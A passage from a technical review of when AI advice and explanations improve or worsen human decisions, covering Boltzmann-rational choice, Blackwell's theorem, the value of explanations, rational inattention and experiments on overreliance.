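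To see why the order changes, let h(u) = u·σ(βu) be her average utility when the better flag is worth u and she knows it. The manual page gives her the average of h(1) and h(7), while the summary gives her h(4), where 4 is the average of 1 and 7. Detail helps if the graph of h curves upward, because the average of two points on it then lies above the graph, and hurts if the graph curves downward.

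The second derivative of h has the same sign as 2 − x·tanh(x/2), where x = βu. This is positive for x below about 2.4 and negative above it. For an unreliable person, a larger u raises both the prize and her chance of getting it, so h curves upward. A reliable person is already almost certain to get the prize, so a larger u barely raises her chance. When β is below 0.34, h curves upward all the way from u = 1 to u = 7, so the manual page must be better. When β is above 2.4, h curves downward over the whole range, so the summary must be better. For β between these values, h curves upward at small u and downward at large u, and the two effects cancel out at β = 0.77.

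Emmons and colleagues prove more general results for a single decision with any number of options. If β is small enough, extra information never lowers the person's average utility. When β is zero, what she sees makes no difference. As β rises from zero, her utility initially grows at a rate equal to the variance of the options' expected utilities, and extra information never lowers this variance on average. In the flag example, the rate is 6.25 with the manual page and 4 with the summary.

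If β is large enough, the person does better without information that changes only the size of the best option's lead. Her rare mistakes occur mostly when the lead is small, and the information makes it small in some cases. But if the information sometimes changes which option is best, she is better off having it, provided β is large enough.

*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives another example in which more information hurts, which can be recast as a purchase. A product is worth 5 to the buyer with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it is not worth buying, and keeping her money is worth 4. At β ≈ 0.69, she averages 3.765 if the two good types carry the same badge and 3.761 if she can tell them apart. Telling them apart raises her chance of buying the better type from 94% to 97%, but lowers her chance of buying the other from 94% to 89%.

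Conversely, suppose a badge covers every product worth buying and some that aren't, but a rational buyer would still buy a product with the badge. Feng and colleagues prove that removing the badge from some of the bad products never lowers the buyer's average utility, whatever her β.

The guarantee that information never hurts can also fail because of errors in belief. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that some information can be worse than none for someone who overreacts to news, even with only two actions. In the biopsy case with ε at 0.5, suppose a test result raises the risk of disease from 20% to 40%, but the doctor takes it to be 60%. She orders a biopsy, which is worth 0.4 on average. Without the test, she would have waited and got 0.5. The same paper shows that someone who always prefers more information, and for whom strictly more information is always useful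 in some decision, must update by Bayes' rule.

### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulate a game that combines private information with noisy choice. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's utility is the sum of its two qualities. The person sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can only hide products from her. She chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula, based on the quality she sees, and takes what she sees at face value. When hiding a given number of products, the assistant should hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any second quality it has not seen as 0.5.

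In the first experiment, the assistant sees the second quality of two products, and β ranges from 0.01 to 100. Emmons and colleagues estimate the average utility from 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. At β = 0.01, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. As β rises, hiding more products lowers the average utility by a larger amount, because it wastes what she knows about the first quality.

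The averages at the two extremes, random choice and perfect choice of the highest first quality, can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Random choice (β = 0) | Perfect choice (β = ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

The assistant should hide one product even from a person who chooses perfectly by what she sees, because hiding a product is the assistant's only way to tell her that the product's second quality is poor.

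Emmons and colleagues then vary how many products the assistant has private information about. With none, hiding more products steadily lowers the average utility, as one would expect from their theorem. With more private information, it is better to hide more products, but only up to a point. In the limit of perfect choice, an assistant that sees all five second qualities does best by hiding two or three products, which gives an average utility of 1.417. If it could instead tell her the five numbers, and she added them to what she sees, she would average 1.477.

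### Evidence from people

Emmons and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that future work should do so and try other models of human choice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, although its system withholds a machine-learning model's predictions, while the assistants above withhold facts. For each case, the system estimates how much seeing the prediction would reduce people's errors. It then shows the predictions with the largest expected benefits, up to a limit, and withholds any with no expected benefit.

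Giacchetta and colleagues first applied this method to existing records of people judging whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without the predictions and 76% of the time with them. Showing predictions selectively raised accuracy to about 81% when the system could show them for up to 30% of emails. A simpler rule, showing predictions for the hardest emails to classify, never did better than showing none. Predictions don't necessarily help with hard cases. With noisy photographs, the predictions were usually useful, and showing all of them raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. Selective showing reached 86%, but only when the system could show up to 90% of the predictions.

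They then compared this system with letting people decide when to request a prediction, in two studies with 545 participants in total. On photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the system decided and 77% when they decided themselves. On emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%).

One possible reason is that people in the email study followed 85% of the predictions the system chose to show them, but 96% of those they requested. Giacchetta and colleagues did not design the studies to establish whether this gap caused the difference between the two tasks. The gap would be hard to capture with the Boltzmann model, in which a person's response to a signal depends on the expected utilities it implies, not on who decided she should see it.

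## Can an explanation help someone who already reasons perfectly?

An assistant that filters a list or hides a prediction changes what a person can learn about the world, but most explanations of AI predictions do not. Like the map in the biopsy case, they are garblings of what the receiver can already see. Guo and colleagues prove a general result about such explanations and use it to work out what an explanation could be worth to someone who falls short of the rational model.

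They begin with a decision problem. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a utility for each combination of action and state, and a joint probability distribution over the states and the signals that the receiver may see. The rational benchmark for a signal V is

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | V] ],

where a is an action, s is the state, u is the utility and the outer average runs over all values of V. Without a signal the rational receiver has to treat every case alike, and her average is R(∅).

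In the biopsy case with ε at 0.5, suppose that there are four equally common kinds of radiograph:

| Radiograph | Risk score | Probability of disease | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense spot | 70% | 100% | Biopsy | 1.0 |
| Diffuse shadow | 70% | 40% | Wait | 0.5 |
| Faint streaks | 20% | 30% | Wait | 0.5 |
| Clear | 20% | 10% | Wait | 0.5 |

A rational doctor averages 0.6 with the score alone. The radiograph raises her average to 0.625 because she no longer orders biopsies for patients with a diffuse shadow.

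### Why the explanation adds nothing

Call the radiograph x, the score y, and the map of image regions that explains the score z. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that R(x, y, z) = R(x, y). The proof can be set out in three steps:

1. The software always produces the same map from the same radiograph and score. Given x and y, the probability of seeing that map is therefore 1, whether the patient is ill or healthy.
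2. A signal that is equally likely in both states doesn't change a belief formed by Bayes' rule, so P(disease | x, y, z) = P(disease | x, y).
3. With the same belief about every patient, the doctor takes the same actions and gets the same average utility.

Guo and colleagues reach this conclusion through Blackwell's theorem. The radiograph and score together are a garbling of all three signals, and vice versa, so the two sets have the same benchmark. Some explanation methods use random numbers, for example to test how the score changes when parts of the image are blanked out. This doesn't affect the argument, because the random numbers are unrelated to the patient's health.

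The same reasoning applies to the score, which the software computed from the radiograph. A rational doctor averages 0.625 with the radiograph alone, and neither the score nor the map can raise that.

The map doesn't help a Boltzmann-rational doctor either, because it doesn't change the expected utilities of her options. An explanation can therefore help only if something other than noisy choice impairs the receiver's decisions.

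### When the explanation carries something new

The proof assumes the receiver has seen everything that went into the explanation. A doctor who gets the score and the map without the radiograph can use the map to tell a spot from a shadow, which raises her average from 0.6 to 0.625. An explanation that quotes a medical record she hasn't read can also help her, even if she reasons perfectly.

She also has to know how often each kind of radiograph goes with disease, because Guo and colleagues' rational receiver knows the whole joint distribution. A newly qualified doctor might apply Bayes' rule flawlessly and still not know this. Both the score and an explanation that shows her a similar patient with a known diagnosis would then give her information about the thousands of past cases that the model learned from. Guo and colleagues write that offering people explanations "assumes irrationality",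 but in their framework irrationality includes inexperience.

Another exception arises when the uncertainty is about the AI model itself. Guo and colleagues demonstrate their method on a model audit. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. They then picked one of the two at random to continue each test text, and a judge had to decide whether it was the model trained on toxic comments. In some conditions the judge also saw descriptions of one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to recognise.

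If the model is fixed, Proposition 1 applies to its internal activity, because the input determines that activity. But in an audit, two models could write the same harmless sentence with different internal activity, so even a perfect reasoner can learn something from a description of that activity that they can't learn from the text.

In this demonstration, a language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the feature descriptions and also acted as the judge, with no human participants. The demonstration shows how to carry out such an evaluation, but it is poor evidence about human auditors, because the descriptions may be much harder for people to use than for the model that wrote them.

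### Two limited receivers

If a receiver has seen all the evidence and knows the distribution, an explanation can help her only by making up for some limit in how she uses that information. Guo and colleagues describe two such receivers.

The misinformed receiver perceives only a garbled version of the evidence. Suppose the doctor can't tell a dense spot from a diffuse shadow on the radiograph. She then averages 0.6, just as she would with the score alone. A map that outlines a small area for a spot and a wide one for a shadow is not a garbling of what she perceives, and it can raise her average to 0.625. This works only if the map is easier to read than the radiograph. Guo and colleagues argue that anyone who presents such explanations implicitly assumes this.

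The misoptimising receiver has accurate beliefs but chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The explanation can't improve her beliefs about the case, so Guo and colleagues instead model it as helping her estimate the probability c that the AI is right, perhaps by letting her compare the features the AI relied on with those she considers important. She then follows the AI with probability c and otherwise chooses as before.

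Suppose the evidence makes one of two answers 80% likely, and a correct answer is worth 1. On her own, she picks the likelier answer 65% of the time and is right 59% of the time. If the AI recommends the likelier answer and she correctly estimates c at 80%, she is right 76% of the time. If she always followed the AI, she would be right 80% of the time.

This account is less convincing than the first. It assumes that someone who chooses erratically between two answers can flawlessly follow a rule for combining her judgment with the AI's. The account also doesn't show why she needs an explanation, since a calibrated confidence score would give her c directly.

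### Three measures of value

Guo and colleagues propose three measures for researchers who want to evaluate an explanation:

- The theoretical value is R(x) − R(∅), the most that a rational receiver could gain from the features of the case.
- The human-complementary value is R(x, d) − R(d), where d is the decision that a person makes without the explanation. It measures how much the features could add to the information that her decisions already reflect.
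- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average utility when they get the explanation.

In the biopsy example, the theoretical value is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. If a doctor orders a biopsy for every patient with the higher score and no others, her decisions carry the same information as the score, so the complementary value is 0.625 − 0.6 = 0.025. If the map then leads her to skip the biopsy for half the patients with a diffuse shadow, her average rises from 0.6 to 0.6125. The behavioural value is therefore 0.0125, half the complementary value.

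Guo and colleagues also estimated the theoretical value from real chest radiographs. They used blood tests for heart problems to decide who counted as ill. At ε = 0.5, the value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. In a second example, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduces a rational agent's average error in pricing it by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already knows a person's guess at the price, the same facts reduce the error by only 9 points, because the guess reflects much of the same information.

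The theoretical value is the same for every explanation of a given case, because it depends only on the decision problem. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how well a rational receiver would do with each explanation alone. In the radiograph data, similar past cases carried more information than LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score the importance of each feature. All of them carried far less than the radiographs. Guo and colleagues caution that this ranking may not match how useful the explanations are to people.

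The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value. A doctor who orders a biopsy for everybody averages 0.45, so an explanation that led her to decide perfectly would raise her average by 0.175. An explanation with a low theoretical value may therefore still help people who do worse than they would by ignoring the evidence.

The complementary value has a similar limitation, because it measures the information in people's decisions, not how good the decisions are. A doctor who mixes up the two scores and orders biopsies only for low-risk patients averages 0.35. A rational observer who saw her decisions could reverse them and average 0.6, so the complementary value is still only 0.025, although the doctor herself could gain 0.275.

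### What a random heatmap can do

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones written by crowd workers. Half the reviews were deceptive, and people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. A simple classifier was right 87% of the time. When people saw its predictions, their accuracy rose to 61.9%.

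Some participants saw an explanation as well as the verdict. One group got a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the classifier. Another got two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, and a third got a heatmap that shaded words at random. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, accuracy rose by 0.10 with the classifier heatmaps, 0.08 with the similar reviews and 0.07 with the random heatmaps.

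A rational receiver would ignore random shading, since it carries no information about the review or the classifier. Yet random shading produced about 70% of the gain that the real heatmap did, probably because it made people follow the classifier more often. Lai and Tan report that people agreed with 78.7% of the classifier's verdicts when they saw the real heatmap and 73.4% when they saw the random one.

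A short calculation shows how much of the accuracy this explains. If people agree with a fraction m of the verdicts, regardless of whether these are correct, their accuracy is

0.87m + 0.13(1 − m).

This gives 71.2% for the real heatmap, where actual accuracy was 72.5%, and 67.3% for the random one, where actual accuracy was about 69%. So telling good verdicts from bad ones added very little to people's accuracy, and it added no more with the real heatmap than with the random one.

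People were right to follow the classifier more often here, since always following it would have given a score of 87%. But the behavioural value doesn't show whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them, so a random explanation is a useful control. The difference of 0.03 between the two heatmaps is a better estimate of what the choice of words contributed than the full 0.10.

Persuasion is much less useful when the AI is no more accurate than the person. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, using reviews chosen so that the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people were. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw phrases highlighted by the AI or by an expert.

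In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues find that the explanations hardly changed accuracy. For the beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues report 89% accuracy without highlights and 88% when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. The highlights helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. People could still have done better, because the experimenters had picked unambiguous reviews that a careful reader should nearly always get right.

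### Pointing out what people miss

An explanation could do more than persuade by drawing attention to information that people fail to use. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of SHAP designed to do this. Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among the features of the case. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one moves the prediction, and averages over all the orders in which they could be added. The new version instead divides up the prediction's complementary value, so a feature scores highly if it makes the prediction more useful to someone who already knows the decisions people make on their own.

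In the experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI model's estimate. They saw six facts about each house, but the experimenters had disguised the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on unfamiliar scales. The experiment used two AI models with almost equal accuracy, one that used all six facts and one that used only the four that people could understand.

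With the six-fact model, the AI's help reduced people's average percentage error by 5.96 points without an explanation, 5.88 points with ordinary SHAP, and 6.94 points when the SHAP display also highlighted the features that people tend to miss.

The experiment had no random highlights, so some of the extra point could come from persuasion. However, with the four-fact model, the highlighted version reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across all conditions. Evidently, not every highlight improves people's estimates. The size of the benefit outside the laboratory is uncertain, because the experimenters created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features.

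### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for a stricter condition, that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's advice. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is far quicker than searching for a path herself.

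The check can't prove that there is no way out, because a path that crosses a wall rules out only that path. Whether the check helps also depends on the question. If the AI recommends the nearest of three exits and draws only the path to that exit, she can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

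Most explanations in the research literature show which features influenced a prediction, but this is rarely enough to tell whether the prediction is correct. An AI can give plausible reasons for a wrong prediction. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, it calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, but the review ends in disappointment. A person may also reject a correct prediction after noticing that the AI reached it for bad reasons.

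As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies and record whether people working with the AI did better than either alone. People working with the AI did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three tasks, they also did better without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The five tasks, which include mazes and trivia questions, also have clear answers, unlike predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

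Guo and colleagues reply that verification is necessary only for a receiver who knows nothing about how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the truth. Such a receiver has no basis for judging an explanation unless it directly contains information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct. Someone with relevant knowledge can benefit from an explanation that doesn't prove the answer is correct. For example, a doctor who knows what dense spots mean can use a map that highlights one, even though the map doesn't establish that the patient is ill. How much she benefits depends on how well her knowledge fits what the explanation shows and on where her reasoning falls short.

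Part of the disagreement is about what counts as helping. Fok and Weld want the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone, whereas Guo and colleagues count any gain over having no explanation. In the hotel review experiment, the heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10, but people still did much worse than the classifier, so Fok and Weld list it as a failure.

The maze also fits Guo and colleagues' framework. The path is a garbling of the maze, so a rational receiver, who would see the way out at once, gains nothing from it. The path helps people because their reasoning is limited in a particular way: they can check a route more easily than they can find one. It is therefore an open empirical question how often explanations that can't be checked do more than persuade. The house-price experiment suggests that they sometimes do, since no highlight can verify a price, but this is a single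 result from an artificial task.

### A yardstick and its estimation

The rational benchmark would poorly predict what people do. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions carried only about 30%. Rational receivers would have reached at least 65% by using the predictions alone. Even if people are not Bayesian, the benchmark can be used to measure how much useful information they had but did not use.

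Estimating the benchmark from cases with known outcomes is difficult when the evidence is complex. No two radiographs are identical, for example, so each one appears in the data with a single outcome. A simulated rational receiver would memorise these outcomes and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore sort similar cases into groups and treat each group as a single signal. They choose the grouping with which the simulated receiver performs best, provided it does almost as well on cases it has not seen.

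Grouping can also make the benchmark too low. If dense spots and diffuse shadows fall in the same group, the estimated benchmark in the biopsy example is 0.6, and a radiologist who can tell them apart will beat it. To keep the benchmark an upper bound, Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the grouped evidence too. For radiographs, this could mean showing a composite of several patients' images, which is very different from what a radiologist sees at work.

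The utilities may be uncertain as well. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretical value at every threshold for action and taking the lowest result. This is always zero over the full range of thresholds, because at a low enough threshold every patient gets a biopsy whatever the radiograph shows. The method is more informative if experts can narrow the range. If they agree that ε lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the radiograph in the example is worth at least 0.05.

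People may also know things that the dataset leaves out. A doctor who has examined the patient could beat a benchmark based only on the radiograph. Researchers can allow for this by adding her unaided decision to the evidence, but that captures only the private knowledge that affected her decision. Guo and colleagues also accept that for some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up, past data may not predict the future well enough to support a benchmark.

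## Can accurate advice lead to worse decisions when checking takes effort?

The earlier examples assume that the rational doctor takes no time or effort to read the radiograph, the score and anything else she has. A real doctor has to spend time on each, and a convincing score may lead her to skip the rest. Economists study this with a model called rational inattention, introduced by Christopher Sims, in which an otherwise rational receiver needs effort to take in information. Before she acts, she chooses what to find out and how precisely.

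In the standard version, checking costs her

λ × (entropy of her belief before checking − average entropy afterwards),

where λ is the price of a unit of information. Economists call these Shannon costs. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain that the cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to ask. They prove that if she checks optimally, she takes action i with probability

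P(i) = p(i)·exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ p(j)·exp(v(j)/λ),

where v(i) is the action's true utility in the case at hand and p(i) is how often she takes that action across all cases. If the actions look alike to her beforehand, the p(i) are equal and this becomes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ.

However, the two receivers make mistakes for different reasons. A Boltzmann-rational receiver sometimes picks the action she knows has the lower expected utility. An inattentive receiver always picks the action that looks best to her, and she makes mistakes only because she stops checking before she is certain.

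Suppose 45% of the doctor's patients are ill, ε is 0.5, and she can make further checks at λ = 0.25. Her best plan is to check just enough to leave the probability of disease at either 88% or 12%. She then orders a biopsy for 85% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones. A Boltzmann-rational doctor with β = 4 who can't check orders one for 45% of each group. If only 10% of patients are ill, the first doctor doesn't check and never orders a biopsy, while the Boltzmann-rational doctor still orders one for 17% of patients.

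Matějka and McKay point out other differences. Listing a biopsy twice doesn't affect the inattentive doctor's choice, because she knows in advance that the two entries are the same. Adding an option can even make her more likely to choose an existing one. A new option with high stakes may give her a reason to investigate, and she may then find that an option she had always ignored is the best.

### Better decisions or less effort

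Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who gets free advice before she decides what to check, when checking takes effort. Her gross utility is the expected utility of her final decision, and her net utility is gross utility minus the effort of checking. She maximises net utility, but other people may see only her decision.

In the biopsy example, the doctor's gross utility without the risk score is 0.665, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.081. With the score, she starts from 70% or 20% instead of 45%, but she still checks until she reaches 88% or 12%. Her gross utility is therefore still 0.665, while the effort of checking subtracts only 0.048, so the score saves her effort without benefiting her patients.

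An earlier paper, *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024), studies a similar choice between two actions with two possible states. It proves that the machine's input never lowers accuracy or net utility, although it can increase one type of error and the effort people put in.

For example, suppose 15% of patients are ill and checking takes so much effort that a doctor does it only when the risk is between 20% and 80%. On her own, she treats nobody and is right 85% of the time. A machine then correctly clears 70% of the patients, leaving the others with a 50% risk. She now checks these patients and gets 80% of them right, so her overall accuracy rises to 94%. Missed cases fall from 15% to 3% of all patients, but unnecessary treatments rise from zero to 3%, and she works harder. Boyacı and colleagues find that advice increases people's effort when they are most constrained,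 for instance by time pressure.

Chen and colleagues give a general test for whether advice can lower gross utility. Let G(μ) be the gross utility of someone who starts from belief μ and then checks in the way that maximizes her net utility. Advice moves her from μ to one of several new beliefs, whose probability-weighted average is μ. If G is convex, its average over the new beliefs is at least G(μ), so advice never lowers gross utility on average. If G is not convex, there are two beliefs for which some weighted average of G is lower than G at the same weighted average of the beliefs. Advice with two possible messages can move someone from that average belief to one of the two, which lowers her gross utility on average.

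With only two states, such as ill and healthy, G is always convex. A belief is then a single number, and her best utility without checking is a convex function of that number because it is the maximum of several straight lines. Where checking is worthwhile, it moves her belief to one end or the other of an interval, so G follows the straight line joining the curve's values at the two ends. Replacing part of a convex curve with such a line leaves the curve convex.

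This result holds for any set of actions and payoffs, provided the effort of checking equals the average reduction in some concave measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues explain that when there are only two possible states, advice can change how much the decision-maker checks but cannot shift her checking from one question to another.

### A correct flag that stops the checking

Accurate advice can do harm even when there are only three possible states. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be a mild case, a severe case or someone for whom the treatment is dangerous. Not treating is worth 0, and λ is 1. An AI system then flags every severe case and no others.

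| Patient | Share of patients | Utility of treatment | Treatment rate without the flag | Treatment rate with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment is dangerous | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without the flag, the doctor checks patients because she might find a severe case, and her checks also identify many of the mild cases. With the flag, she treats the severe cases at once. Among the other patients, treatment helps one in three a little and seriously harms the rest. Checking which ones it would help isn't worth the effort, so she treats none of them.

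Her gross utility falls from 0.364 to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%. Severe cases contribute 0.043 more and patients in danger from treatment contribute 0.026 more, but mild cases contribute 0.133 less. Her checking effort falls from 0.244 to zero, so her net utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If she had been unable to check, the flag would have raised her gross utility from 0 to 0.300.

A complete diagnosis from the AI would raise gross utility to 0.600. Decision quality therefore falls before it rises as the advice improves from nothing to the flag and then to a full diagnosis. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice exists, some sequence of increasingly informative signals produces this pattern.

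Making checks less effortful reduces the harm in this example but doesn't remove it. At λ = 0.5, the doctor averages 0.533 without the flag and 0.505 with it, because she still looks for mild cases.

These results are consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns the quantity the decision maker is trying to maximise. Chen and colleagues prove that, with Shannon costs, advice never lowers net utility, because she can always repeat the checks she would have made without the advice, and on average they take no more effort than before.

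This holds for Shannon costs but may not hold for other cost functions. Chen and colleagues give a second treatment example that measures uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In that example, advice lowers gross utility from 1.113 to 0.863 and net utility from 0.629 to 0.496. The advice makes the original checks take more effort on average, because the effort depends on what she already believes and she can't forget the advice.

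### Attention to the wrong category

Advice can also do harm by changing what a person looks for. Chen and colleagues' next example is a triage nurse who sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine one. A correct answer is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one, and a wrong answer is worth 0. Each serious category has a probability of 12.7%, and the routine category 62%. Checking takes a lot of effort, with λ = 100.

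Without advice, the nurse always picks one of the three serious categories, because even a poor guess among them is worth more on average than a safe guess of "routine". She therefore concentrates her checks on telling the three apart. With advice, she receives one of two messages from the AI. The first, sent in 80% of cases, raises the probability of a routine case to 70%, and the second lowers it to 30%. After the first message, she usually answers "routine" and checks much less.

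Gross utility falls slightly, from 4.594 to 4.567, while net utility rises from 4.192 to 4.349. The choice probabilities in the example imply a much larger shift between patients. She correctly classifies 19% of serious cases, down from 40%, and 77% of routine cases, up from zero. Her overall accuracy rises from 15% to 55%, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would consider the system a great success.

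Chen and colleagues prove that in classification tasks like this one, with Shannon costs, advice cannot lower gross utility if every correct answer is worth the same or if there are only three categories. Their general test compares what a category contributes when it first receives attention with what the other categories lose. By that test, no advice could lower gross utility here if a correct routine answer were worth between about 7.2 and 30 instead of 5.

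A shortlist of possible answers could redirect attention in a similar way. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) applies rational inattention to prediction sets, which list the labels a model rates as plausible. It suggests that a person may use the list to decide which labels to consider, and may find only a few worth checking.

### Advice that is easier to read

So far, we have assumed that reading the advice takes no effort. Chen and colleagues also consider someone for whom interpreting the advice and investigating the case herself each take effort. They prove that making the advice easier to interpret can lower gross utility.

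The proof compares two extreme cases. If interpreting the advice takes more effort per unit of information than investigating directly, the decision-maker ignores the advice and decides as well as she would have without it. If interpreting it takes no effort, she reads it in full, and advice like the severe-case flag then leads her to stop investigating.

Decisions can be worst when advice takes moderate effort to interpret. In a numerical example, a person guesses which of three positions is correct and loses the square of her guess's distance from it. Her gross utility is 3.712 without advice and 3.467 when interpreting the advice takes no effort. It is lowest, at 3.452, when the effort of interpretation is about 0.23 per unit of information. At that level, she reads enough to lose interest in investigating, but less than she would if reading took no effort. Above about 0.41, she ignores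 the advice, and her gross utility returns to 3.712.

Making the investigation itself easier doesn't have this effect. With a lower λ, she gathers at least as much information as before, and she gathers more only if it improves her decisions. So it matters whether an explanation makes the AI's answer easier to understand or easier to check.

### Whose utility counts

Chen and colleagues focus on gross utility because organisations often judge decisions separately from the effort behind them, which the decision maker bears and others can't easily observe. Gross utility is clearly the better measure for a patient, because she bears the results of the treatment but not the doctor's effort in choosing it.

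The doctor's effort still matters, and net utility may be the right measure for a hospital if the time she saves goes to other patients. In the treatment example, checking takes 0.244 in effort and improves decisions by 0.064, so the flag is worthwhile for anyone who gives the doctor's effort more than about 26% of the weight she gives it herself. A hospital could reasonably welcome the flag if its doctors are overworked, but probably should not if they use the time they save to leave early.

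The choice of measure also affects what counts as a mistake. A doctor who stops checking after seeing the flag is not being irrational, and training her to reason better would not make her start checking again. The hospital would have to make checking easier, reward her for doing it, or have the AI identify the mild cases too.

### Testing costs and benefits with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In five studies, 731 online participants tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies had found it 83.5% of the time. The main outcome was overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

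The first study, with 340 participants, compared a bare suggestion with one that also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest, with 50 × 50 cells, it reduced overreliance. The estimated effect was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. (These are units of their statistical model, not percentage points.)

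The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to use. For 170 new participants, the AI described its path in words, such as "left, up, right". People overrelied on the AI more with the written path than with the highlighted one in both medium and large mazes, and an exploratory analysis found the written path no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

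In a fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus (an effect of 0.93, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.46). In a fifth study, 76 people chose between working with an explanation and earning more without one. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

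The Boltzmann model can explain the effect of the bonus but not the effect of the highlighting, because the highlighted path adds no information to what the maze already shows. Rational inattention can explain both if the path makes checking take less effort.

The size of the bonus effect is harder to explain. With Shannon costs, multiplying the stakes by 50 has the same effect as dividing λ by 50, which should almost eliminate overreliance. Yet the estimated effect was less than half that of the highlighting in the same study (2.47). Participants may have had other reasons to care about getting the answer right, in which case the bonus raised their total stakes much less than fiftyfold. The result is also compatible with a looser theory in which people make more effort when the reward is larger.

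Rational inattention also suggests that overreliance is not a reliable sign of bad decisions. Suppose all four exits look equally likely at first, and a person working alone would be right 83.5% of the time. With Shannon costs and an AI that is right 80% of the time, she would accept 79% of its wrong suggestions, yet her accuracy would still be 83.5%, so the AI would only save her effort. If an explanation then halved the effort that checking takes, she would accept only 5% of the wrong suggestions, and her accuracy would rise to almost 99%. Someone who would be right less than 80% of the time on her own would never check this AI's suggestions.

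Every correct exit within a maze was worth the same, and Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out harm from advice in that case. The experiments therefore support the assumption that people respond to the effort of checking, but they don't test the prediction that accurate advice can make decisions worse.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond mazes. The explanations always exposed the AI's errors, which real explanations often fail to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages but stopped them early because the effects did not appear large. They suggest that even the longer passages were easy to skim, so the highlights saved little effort. They also mention a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool.

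Later work has developed the theory more than it has tested it. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) identifies only a few studies that apply rational inattention to people working with AI. Chen and colleagues recommend recording both people's final decisions and the tests, searches and record reviews they carry out after receiving advice. An experiment on their main prediction would also need a group without advice and a task with at least three relevant states, such as deciding whether to treat a patient who may be a mild case, a severe case or someone the treatment would harm.

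## What is lost when an adviser misjudges how rational its audience is?

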